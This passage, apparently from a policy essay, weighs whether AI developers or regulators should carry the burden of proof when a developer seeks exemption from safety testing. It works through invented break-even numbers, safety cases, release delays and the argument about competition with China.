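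Other people bear most of the harm if an exemption goes wrong, so a developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will ask for exemptions that are bad for everyone else. Liability can correct part of this. Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of making innovators ask for permission, lists lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law among the existing remedies in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would have little reason to seek a dangerous waiver. But no company can pay more than it owns, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker. This argument for putting the burden on the claimant is therefore weak for small, traceable harms and strong for enormous or untraceable ones.

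Druzin and colleagues rest much of their case for precaution on the fact that some harms cannot be undone. The principle they defend forbids postponing preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. A wrong refusal is usually easier to repair than a wrong waiver, because the developer can run the tests or apply again next month, though that does little for a patient who needed the product in the meantime. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against strict controls on AI models, argues that the effects of regulation may be impossible to undo as well. That is a fair concern for a legislature about to enact a duty, but it matters less for a single waiver, because refusing one claimant today doesn't commit the regulator to refusing the next.

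The last reason for putting the burden on the claimant is that the legislature decided the duty was worth having when it enacted it, and the claimant wants to reopen that decision for itself alone. In the wider debate over AI regulation, by contrast, most opponents of precaution are arguing about whether the duty should exist at all. How much weight the legislature's decision deserves depends on how well it did its work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the urge to legislate on new technology is usually stronger than the justification for it. Legislatures also have typical cases in mind, so a claimant with an unusual system may be raising something that nobody considered. But if the complaint is that the duty is useless for everyone, the remedy is to amend the law, because a waiver for one company would leave all its competitors bound by a useless duty.

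### Counting the errors

None of these reasons settles how much the choice matters. An invented example helps, though its numbers describe no real regulator.

Suppose developers request 100 exemptions. Eighty are harmless and worth $5 million each to society, and 20 are harmful and cost society H million dollars each. Nobody can tell them apart in advance. If the law grants requests by default, the regulator has to find the harmful ones and, say, stops half of them. All 80 harmless requests are granted, which is worth $400 million, but so are ten harmful ones. The net value in millions of dollars is 400 − 10H.

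If the law refuses exemptions by default, each claimant must spend $1 million to prove its case. 90% of the harmless requests then succeed, worth $360 million in total, along with one harmful request (5% of the harmful ones). After subtracting $100 million for the proofs, the net value is $260 million minus H, the cost of one harmful exemption. The two rules have the same net value when 9H = $140 million, so refusal by default is better if a harmful exemption costs more than about $15.6 million.

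In general, the break-even value of H is (400 × (1 − *a*) + 100*c*) ÷ (20 × (1 − *s* − *e*)), provided the denominator is positive. Here *a* and *e* are the shares of harmless and harmful requests, respectively, that succeed when the law refuses by default, *s* is the share of harmful requests that the regulator stops when the law grants by default, and *c* is the cost of each proof in millions. The results below change one assumption at a time.

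| Changed assumption | Refusal by default is better once H exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $15.6m |
| The regulator stops 20% of harmful requests, not 50% | $9.3m |
| The regulator stops 90% of harmful requests | $140m |
| Each proof costs $100,000 | $5.6m |
| Each proof costs $4m | $48.9m |
| Only 30% of harmless requests succeed | $42.2m |
| 40% of harmful requests succeed in spite of the proof | $70m |
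| Only 2 of the 100 requests are harmful | $166m |

The answer depends most on how well each side can detect a harmful request. If the regulator could stop 95% of harmful requests unaided, granting by default would be better whatever the size of H. Granting by default would also be better if half of the harmful claimants could meet the burden of proof, because the requirement would then cost money and stop no more harmful requests than the regulator would have stopped anyway. If H exceeds $260 million, even refusal by default loses money, and the legislature would do better to offer no exemption.

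H is an average, and the damage from AI may be very uneven. If 19 of the 20 harmful requests cost nothing and the last causes a $400 million disaster, H is $20 million and the claimant should carry the burden. Yet a regulator could review exemptions for years and see almost none that caused damage.

Officials will rarely know H, but they may not need to. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes break-even analysis for cases where people can bound an outcome but cannot say how likely each value is. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having anywhere in that range. Likewise, if everyone agrees that H is at least $20 million, they don't have to agree on whether it is $20 million or $20 billion. But if the plausible range runs from $1 million to $1 billion, the method gives no answer.

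The example also assumes a fixed set of requests, but a law that grants exemptions by default would probably attract more bad ones, since claimants lose nothing by asking. This favours putting the burden on the claimant, though it is hard to guess by how much.

### The case for making the regulator prove it

The opposing view holds that people should be free to do anything nobody has shown to be harmful, without asking permission first. Thierer calls this permissionless innovation. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) quotes his definition, under which society should allow experiments with new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm.

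Thierer's reasons are largely practical. People improve technologies through trial and error, so a law that forbids trials also prevents people from learning from them. Precautionary rules stop many things that would have turned out fine, and they miss the failures that nobody foresaw. The harm is hard to see because it consists of inventions that never appeared. His favourite example is nuclear power, which he thinks regulators more or less eliminated through excessive precaution. Winter and Bullock, who are not libertarians on this subject, add that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power would have saved.

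American law already puts the burden on the government when it tries to restrict speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that if the US government tried to classify AI research as secret, courts would presume the scheme unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a system of approvals for releasing models would survive a court challenge more easily. Researchers who want to publish would therefore have stronger legal protection than developers who want to sell a model, which seems right.

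"Innocent until proven guilty" is a poor analogy for developers because it protects defendants from punishment. A company that has to test its model for eight weeks, like all its competitors, is not being punished. The argument from learning also fits developers poorly, because a safety test is itself a trial, run where failure does less harm. A developer that skips the test learns less about its model before release and leaves more for the public to discover.

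Thierer makes an exception of his own. In the 2022 essay, he accepts strict precaution when harms are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic *or* directly threatening to life. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, a later profile of him by the think tank where he works, nearly the same list ends in "*and* catastrophic". This may just be loose wording, but it changes who has to justify what. With "or", irreversibility is enough by itself, so a developer hoping to release open weights untested would have to make its case. The "and" version also requires the harm to be highly probable, so it would never cover an uncertain catastrophe, the only kind in dispute.

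### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has a more basic objection to the strong precautionary principle. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and calls for regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But regulation creates risks too, as when banning a drug endangers the patients it would have helped. A principle that forbids every step that might do harm therefore rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between, so in Sunstein's words it "leads in no direction at all". He thinks people find the principle useful only because they look at one risk at a time, mind losses more than they value gains, and pay too little attention to how likely a disaster is.

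This is a convincing objection to making anyone prove the absence of risk. A Hawaii bill came close to doing so, since it would have shifted the burden to innovators "to show that it does not cause harm", according to Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. But it is not much of an objection to a claimant's burden as such, because, as Sunstein remarks, everything depends on what the party with the burden must show. A claimant that must show that the expected benefits of its exemption exceed the expected harms has to look at the risks on both sides, which is what Sunstein wants regulators to do. He also accepts weaker kinds of precaution, and calls the European Commission's version, which compares the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, generally sensible.

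Cases are harder when nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that AI is such a case and that governments should follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy with the best worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, gives an example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take B. Gardiner limits the rule to cases where the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and realistic, and you care little about the gains you would give up.

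Sunstein replies that people may care a lot about the gains from new technology. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule a terrible idea in general, though attractive in some conditions, and warns that strict regulation might rule out "miracles" as well as disasters. This is a serious objection to a ban on advanced AI. It has less force against refusing a waiver from an eight-week test, because society loses only eight weeks of the model's use. Gardiner's condition about small gains is therefore far easier to meet for an exemption than for a whole technology, at least while the required test stays short.

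### If nobody can prove that a model is safe

A developer might object that it could never meet this burden. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, will never do harm. Supporters of strict rules concede much of this. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a certain level of computing power unless developers gave affirmative evidence of safety, but it admits that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". *Shifting the burden of proof* likewise says that researchers have no concrete answer yet about what evidence would be enough. A demand for proof, read literally, would therefore amount to a ban on development.

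This objection is very strong against a duty to prove safety before building anything. But a claimant seeking an exemption can nearly always comply with the duty instead. A developer that cannot show its revision is harmless has to test the revision, not abandon it. Refusing an exemption amounts to a ban only when the duty itself is to prove safety.

The same point holds in the invented example. Suppose no claimant can prove its case, so nobody applies. Refusing by default is then worth nothing, while granting by default is worth 400 − 10H, which is negative once H exceeds $40 million. An impossible burden is wasteful, but when harms are severe it can still be less wasteful than granting exemptions by default.

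### Small firms, incumbents and bad early rules

The cost of proof is largely fixed, so it is hardest on claimants with the least money. In the invented example, an honest claimant pays $1 million for a 90% chance of success, so it will apply only if it expects to keep at least about $1.1 million of the benefit. Many start-ups would not expect to keep that much. Thierer argues that established companies know this and try to use regulation to keep competitors out of their market. The essay on dislightenment adds that if safety rules confine the public to restricted services, people inside the AI companies will have enormous advantages over everybody else.

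These are good reasons to make proof inexpensive to provide, but weaker reasons to move the burden to the regulator, because a regulator that has to prove its case against each company may well avoid the ones with the most lawyers. Small firms also don't always pose small risks. The final training run of the base model behind DeepSeek-R1 apparently cost less than $6 million, according to Winter and Bullock. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests another way to protect small firms, by choosing carefully whom the duty covers. Placing all the safety requirements on the specialists who adapt large models for particular uses would burden "the little guy" and might miss the firms with the most influence over the technology.

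The strongest objection of the group is that early rules may be badly drawn. Another Lawfare article argues that legislators who act quickly get the details wrong, and that their mistakes outlast the technology they had in mind. Winter and Bullock give two examples. The US Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. DeepSeek's model would have made the cost threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, outdated within months. If a safety requirement is a poor fit, a heavy burden of proof on those seeking exemptions keeps everyone subject to it.

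Radical optionality is a proposal that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. Its proponents want reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, and definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. They reject both a pure free market and a licensing system that approves only systems already proven safe, partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

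In terms of the invented example, Winter and Bullock want to raise the share of harmful requests that a regulator can catch by itself. If it rises from 50% to 90%, granting by default becomes the better rule for any H up to $140 million. This is an alternative to burdening claimants, but they say that building such institutions takes years. Their argument suggests leaving the burden on claimants, who can identify the dangerous requests, until a regulator can do so unaided, and lightening it as the regulator improves. The risk of bad drafting also applies equally to exemptions and duties, since legislators in a hurry can write either carelessly.

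### Splitting the burden

The burden can be split between the claimant and the regulator. For example, it could shift to the regulator once the claimant has met a burden of production. An American appeals court divided the burden roughly this way in a 1973 dispute over car emissions.

To test this, suppose every claimant in the invented example files a short technical description that costs $100,000, and the regulator uses the descriptions to decide which requests need full proof. It picks 16 of the 20 harmful requests and, by mistake, 16 of the 80 harmless ones. It grants the other 68 immediately. Full proof works as before, so about 78 harmless requests and about five harmful ones succeed. After $42 million in costs, the net value is $350 million − 4.8H. That beats both simpler rules when H is between about $10 million and $24 million. Below that range, the paperwork isn't worth requiring,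 and above it, every claimant should give full proof.

The regulator's share of the work is the weak point, because any burden that shifts to a regulator is only as strong as the agency's staffing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a proposed US framework, notes that the framework would require a government evaluation before release but let the developer release the model anyway if the evaluators missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the agency having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

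The standard of proof could also rise with the severity of the harm. The ordinary standard, more likely than not, makes sense if a wrong waiver and a wrong refusal cost the same. In the example, a wrong refusal costs $5 million and a wrong waiver costs H, so the official does best to grant a request only if the chance that it is harmful is below $5 million ÷ ($5 million + H). When H is $5 million, that gives the ordinary standard of 50%. When H is $15 million, the official should be 75% sure that the request is harmless, and when H is $495 million, 99% sure. Sunstein proposes a similar scale for evidence of harm. Weak evidence might justify only research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. A developer with a modest case could likewise get a modest exemption, such as permission to serve a thousand users while it finishes the tests.

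A legislature can also ask small firms for less. Free testing by a public laboratory, standard forms and help from officials reduce the cost of proof without lowering the standard. Lowering the standard, however, lets through more harmful systems, and the people they harm are no better off because the developer was small. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that putting the burden on developers is more efficient when a rule covers only a few of them, since few have to pay and the regulator can review each submission promptly and thoroughly. That condition fits developers of the most advanced models better than the thousands of businesses that build on those models.

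### A burden that a developer can meet

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long had to persuade sceptical officials without being able to prove that nothing will ever go wrong. Britain introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The operator keeps the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired, so a case that was once sound can later fail.

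*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) applies the idea to AI. The regulator sets a limit for each serious risk, and the developer has to show that its activities stay below it. This answers much of the complaint that developers are being asked for impossible proof, because they have to show that a risk is acceptably small, not zero. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting the limits with a margin of safety, since estimates will be wrong, and measuring any increase in risk against a suitable baseline.

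*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the simplest and suits the developer who wants to skip eight weeks of tests for a light revision. The developer would claim that the revision offers no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than the model that passed in the spring. As evidence, it could submit a full record of the changes and the results of a few days of the most revealing tests, run on both models with the safeguards off and then on. It would have to explain why the changes could not have created an ability that those tests miss. It would also say which discoveries after release would make it withdraw the claim and do the full tests.

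An honest developer could probably do that for a truly minor revision, but not for a much more capable model, which would have no comparable baseline, so that request should fail. Developers of the most advanced models may no longer be able to argue that their models are incapable of serious harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. These companies therefore have to show that their controls work, which is harder. The essay's writer had earlier found that the companies' test reports did not support their claims even when they were claiming that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

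*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* questions whether developers will produce rigorous safety cases at all. Waiver requests may be the easiest way to find out, because a developer that writes a poor case can still run the tests it wanted waived.

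## Does the need for speed justify an exemption?

Developers who want to skip a safety test often say that people need the model now, and the benefits they have in mind can be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls going into AI because it seemed the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. If AI can do that, eight weeks of testing may delay treatments that patients need. A developer with no competitors could make this argument, so it has to justify an exemption without appealing to competition between companies or countries.

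The need for speed justifies an exemption only if four things are true: the safety requirement causes the delay, the delay is long enough to matter, the lost benefits exceed the risk avoided, and there is no faster way to comply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises a popular version of the argument that goes straight from the belief that oversight causes "prohibitive friction" to the conclusion that protective measures must go. This version leaves most of those premises unsupported. A requirement can delay a release by much less time than it takes to complete. If a developer needs six weeks anyway to finish its safeguards, and can run the tests in the meantime, an eight-week test delays the release by two weeks. The developer's internal schedule would show how much delay the requirement causes, but outsiders rarely see it.

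### What paperwork and testing cost

Most published estimates are in hours and money, not days of delay. The best American figures are in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. For Europe, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two much-cited figures. The only estimate for testing is in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted mandatory tests.

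| Duty | Estimate | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| California: privacy risk assessment | 120 hours per business in the first year | Economists working for the state |
| California: changes to automated decision systems | 240 to 360 hours per business in the first year | The same economists |
| US: proposed reporting rule for frontier developers | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 each for 15 companies | Commerce Department |
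| The same reporting rule | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year | Three chatbots, prompted by Rinehart |
| EU AI Act, for some systems | Up to €400,000, or up to 17% on top of development costs | Earlier studies cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* |
| Testing a frontier model before release | $235,000, against $191 million to train Google's Gemini | Wilson |

The first four rows cover paperwork, or office work much like it. Industry groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low, and they may have been right, since American agencies have a poor record with such estimates. But even the highest figure for the reporting rule, 1,140 hours, is little more than half of one employee's working year. A frontier developer can easily afford that, and its engineers can keep working while someone else writes the report. The burden looks heavier across a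 whole economy, and Rinehart estimates that the two California rules would cost roughly $39 billion to $61 billion over ten years if every covered business had to comply. That is a reason to ask whether ordinary businesses need such rules, but it has little to do with speed.

The European figures are upper estimates, and people quote them loosely. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, but describes it as a share of a system's total cost rather than an extra 17% on top. The draft Act had no duties for general-purpose models in 2021, so the figure is a poor guide to what those duties cost. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) did consider such models. It compared the cost of evaluations and documentation with the investment needed to build a cutting-edge model, and concluded that compliance would not hinder innovation.

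Wilson's estimate for testing is 0.12% of Gemini's training cost. The estimate is two years old, and testing an agent that works for days on its own presumably costs more than testing a chatbot did in 2024. Still, the cost would have to grow a hundredfold to reach even 12%. More importantly, the estimate leaves out time, and $235,000 of testing could take a week or three months. OpenAI reports spending "multiple weeks" attacking and hardening its GPT-5.6 models before it launched them in June 2026, so a law requiring those same tests would not have delayed the launch.

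### Waiting for approval

The speed argument is strongest for approval requirements, because a developer can hire more people to write reports and run tests but can't use them to speed up a government's decision. Under the voluntary arrangement in the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the 30 days are a maximum and that the government can run its tests alongside the company's own.

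The May draft had allowed up to 90 days for review. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled the signing after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, and that President Trump said he did not want a "blocker". Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The argument for speed therefore led to a shorter review for everyone, and no company had to show how the other 60 days would have harmed it.

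On 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The aim was to limit foreign access, according to the technology site Thurrott. The government then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI began on 26 June with a preview for around 20 organisations, a number given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and released the models to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

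An exemption would not have shortened these delays, because no safety duty had caused them. The June order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI had no requirement to be exempted from, no deadline to hold the government to, and no published test to pass. A company in that position needs a proper procedure with a time limit.

### What thirty days are worth

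Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, can be used to estimate the size of such delays. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day hold equals about 1.2 points of progress (14 × 30 ÷ 365).

That pace is already out of date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and by November Epoch had recorded 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores imply a rate of about 27 points a year, though a trend based on two scores is shaky.

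| Length of hold | Points at 14 a year | Points at 27 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6's limited preview) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 30 days (maximum in the June order) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 weeks (the invented testing duty) | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 90 days (maximum in the May draft) | 3.5 | 6.7 |

Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8. A 1.2-point difference is well within the uncertainty about a single model's score, but a 6.7-point difference is about as large as the whole interval.

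This scale only converts days into benchmark performance, though, and nobody knows how many lives or dollars a benchmark point is worth. During a hold, users keep the previous model, so they lose only the difference between it and the new one for a month. The developer can also keep training the next model while the current one waits. If every model waits 30 days, the public therefore stays 30 days behind the developer rather than falling further behind with each release.

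A hold on internal use is more serious because developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a delay can slow progress itself. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train others, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). That article's headline doesn't clearly distinguish release from research. In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Separately, the company paused some releases until it had better safeguards against misuse. The pretraining delay matters more to the speed argument than the paused releases, since everything built on that model will probably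 come later as well.

### When delay helps attackers

The argument for speed is strongest when each day of delay does identifiable harm. Drug approval is the classic example. In AI, the clearest case is a model that finds software flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported signs in July that AI was finding such flaws at scale, with a spike in disclosures after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. If a new model could find a hole in hospital software today, delaying its release by a month gives criminals a month to find the hole first. OpenAI made this complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview, listing "cyber defenders" among the people the process kept from the best tools.

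Even if the delay is real and harmful, that doesn't by itself justify skipping the review and releasing the model to everybody. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #173*, argues that nobody can cleanly separate offensive from defensive ability, and that blocking one would remove much of the model's ability to code. If that is right, a general release helps attackers on the same day as defenders. Attackers may well benefit sooner, because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to find it, write a patch and persuade everyone to install it.

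Releasing the model to selected users first avoids much of the cost of delay. Suppose the model would prevent $10 million of damage a day, so that a 30-day hold costs $300 million. If the organisations that maintain the most important software get the model on the first day, and they account for 80% of the benefit, the hold costs $60 million. If the regulator also cuts the review to ten days, the cost falls to $20 million. A full exemption would save only that $20 million, so it would be worth granting only if the review prevented less than $20 million of expected harm. A review with a one in a thousand chance of averting a $20 billion disaster would prevent that much.

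The example makes early access look a little better than it is, since a trusted partner can leak or misuse a model, and a ten-day review may miss things that a longer one would catch. Selecting partners also has a drawback. OpenAI did not name its 20 or so partners, and a small utility with one IT technician was probably not among them. The June order tries to address this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But the order's sequence is awkward for an emergency, because the government's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so defenders may have to wait too. Giving the government and trusted partners access at the same time would be better when the goal is to patch quickly.

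Speed supports a narrow exemption in a real emergency. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, before a company may use a new model internally for anything but safety testing. If a model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, an outside auditor could let the developer use that version early, for that incident only. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission. A developer could not get this exemption just by arguing that its model is useful.

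Outside emergencies, the usual remedy is to make the review faster. One option in annawang's proposal is to start the waiting period with an earlier version of the model, if it is similar enough to the final one, so that much of the wait passes during training. AI can also do some of the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects AI systems to run evaluations, compile reports and watch for incidents. *Automated Compliance* (2026) also suggests that some duties should take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. That would keep costs down, but until someone decided that AI had reached that point, every developer would be exempt from those duties without having to justify the exemption.

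There are limits to how fast a review can go. Some problems appear only when many agents work together, or when a model works on a long task or builds up memories, and annawang thinks waiting periods may need to grow for that reason. Doubling a regulator's staff would not let it observe a month of behaviour in a week. A developer that says it has no faster way to comply may therefore be right, possibly because the test itself takes that long.

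### Less time to correct mistakes

Fast progress strengthens the case for the duty as well as the case for an exemption. If models improve at 27 points a year instead of 14, a month's hold delays about twice as much improvement for users, as measured on Epoch's scale. But a month with an undetected flaw also does more harm, because the flawed model is more capable and may already have helped to train its successor.

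The value of a delay depends on how people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, extra time reduces risk only through safety research. A short delay can make systems much safer if that research is productive, but the same improvement can take years if it is weak. At the paper's fitted level of productivity, halving the risk takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so a 30-day hold would cut the risk by about a fifth. No company devotes all its computing power to safety, so a real hold would achieve less, unless the tests found a specific fault that engineers could fix.

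MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, counts slower progress as a real drawback but thinks the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies it. MichaelDickens also thinks mandatory testing has only a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, so this conclusion depends almost entirely on how bad the catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely could agree about testing and still prefer an earlier release.

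A developer could answer that it can correct mistakes quickly. The government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, so a company that runs a model on its own servers can evidently switch it off at short notice. Amodei argued in June that regulators should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, much as they can with aircraft. The ability to switch a model off makes a waiver less dangerous for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, which its developer can't recall. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and switching the model off does not undo a break-in that it has already helped with.

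## Does competition justify an exemption?

A developer with rivals also has reason to want to skip a test because a competitor may take its place while its model waits. A company may fear losing customers to domestic rivals, a country may fear falling behind another country (in American debates, nearly always China), and a careful developer may fear losing to a careless one. These fears rest on different facts, so showing that one is justified does little to justify the others.

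### Rivals under the same law

If a safety requirement binds all domestic rivals equally, a company has little reason to complain that it will lose ground to them. Suppose two companies finish comparable models a week apart and both must test for eight weeks. They still release a week apart, and though both lose eight weeks of sales, they don't lose them to each other. But if a regulator gives one company a waiver on competitive grounds, the other loses eight weeks relative to the first and now has a real competitive reason to ask for a waiver too.

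The complaint is fairer when the law exempts some rivals. In California, a start-up with little revenue can train a model as powerful as a large company's without having to publish a safety framework. The White House's August plan to exempt open-weight models from its voluntary testing would give developers of closed models a similar grievance. But unequal treatment is at least as good a reason to end the rival's exemption as to grant another.

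### Falling behind another country

The national version of the argument holds only if the duty significantly slows the country down, the rival country faces no similar duty, the lead matters and lasts, and losing it would be worse than the added risk.

Paperwork and testing cost a frontier developer little money, so any slowdown must come from waiting to release a model. One company's wait slows the country only if that company leads. If the third-best American developer waits eight weeks, the best American model is as good as it was before. Unless the requirement also covers internal use, even the leader can keep using its model for research while it tests the public version, and the armed forces can try it in the meantime.

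The second premise is half true. Chinese developers have their own approvals to wait for, though these are a poor substitute for tests of catastrophic risk. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. Much of the assessment concerned content that China forbids, so a model could pass it and still be good at breaking into computers. The measures also left out systems not offered to the public in China. Chinese officials apparently want to do more. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

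Estimates of the American lead over China differ. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that the performance gap fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Brookings, a Washington think tank, still sees a clear American lead on many benchmarks, including mathematics and long tasks carried out by agents. ABC News reports that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. Benchmark percentages can mislead, because any two models look close once both approach the maximum score.

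Measuring the lead in time is more useful for deciding on an exemption. If American models are six months ahead, an eight-week hold on each release leaves American users about four months ahead. If the lead is only six weeks, the same hold puts them two weeks behind. So a claimant relying on the national argument needs an estimate of the lead in weeks and a reason to think its own model maintains that lead.

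Anyone who seeks an exemption to protect a lead also has to say what the lead is in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States must keep up with China but complains that people who invoke a "lead" rarely explain it. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has more AI in its factories, hospitals and drones. A lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if it lets one side attack power grids undetected. Bauschard also cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if they thought American companies were about to pull decisively ahead, in which case a bigger lead would make the United States less safe.

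Even if losing the lead would be a catastrophe as bad as the accident the test is meant to prevent, a waiver is worth granting only if it lowers the chance of losing the lead by more than it raises the chance of the accident. Moving one model forward by eight weeks might lower the chance of losing the lead by a hundredth of a percentage point, or not at all. The enormous stakes in the national argument don't settle whether to grant the waiver, because both outcomes are assumed to be equally bad.

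There may also be better ways to stay ahead than exemptions. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* describes computing power as almost certainly the largest American advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, likewise named access to chips and chipmaking tools as the most important factor that governments can control. Anthropic has described how democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten controls on chips, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and adopt AI faster. Of these measures, only faster adoption conflicts with safety testing, which would delay it only by the length of the test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, but it also competes directly with Chinese developers, so it would have good reason to mention safety tests if it thought they were making it fall behind.

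### What deregulation would buy

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. While other critics dispute that AI development is an arms race, Abiri accepts this for the sake of argument and asks whether giving up regulation would help a country win.

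He answers that the lead would not last, because AI is software with both civilian and military uses, and its abilities spread within months. A country that dismantled its safety rules would give up permanent protection for a temporary advantage. He also doubts that deregulation reliably makes companies faster. Clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, some companies report that good governance streamlines their work, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.

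His last argument is that deregulation weakens security. In the near term, it removes safeguards against cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In the medium term, it lets small groups get help making biological weapons that only a few state laboratories could once have made. In the long term, it encourages countries to deploy systems they cannot control. Because the same abilities spread to adversaries, each country's attempt to gain an advantage leaves all of them more exposed.

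The claim about innovation is the weakest of these. Abiri cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is a good reason not to fear safety rules, but neither the review nor the example of two successful carmakers shows that such rules make companies innovate faster.

Supporters of deregulation also have strong replies to the remaining arguments. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News, and Leavy (2026) endorses this view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Vice President Vance warned at the 2025 Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. At least three serious arguments lie behind these slogans.

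A shrinking gap can be a reason to hurry. An eight-week delay would matter little if the United States were five years ahead, but it uses up most of the lead if the country is three months ahead. Abiri's figures therefore support his argument about how long any advantage lasts, but they also support his opponents' argument about the harm of delay.

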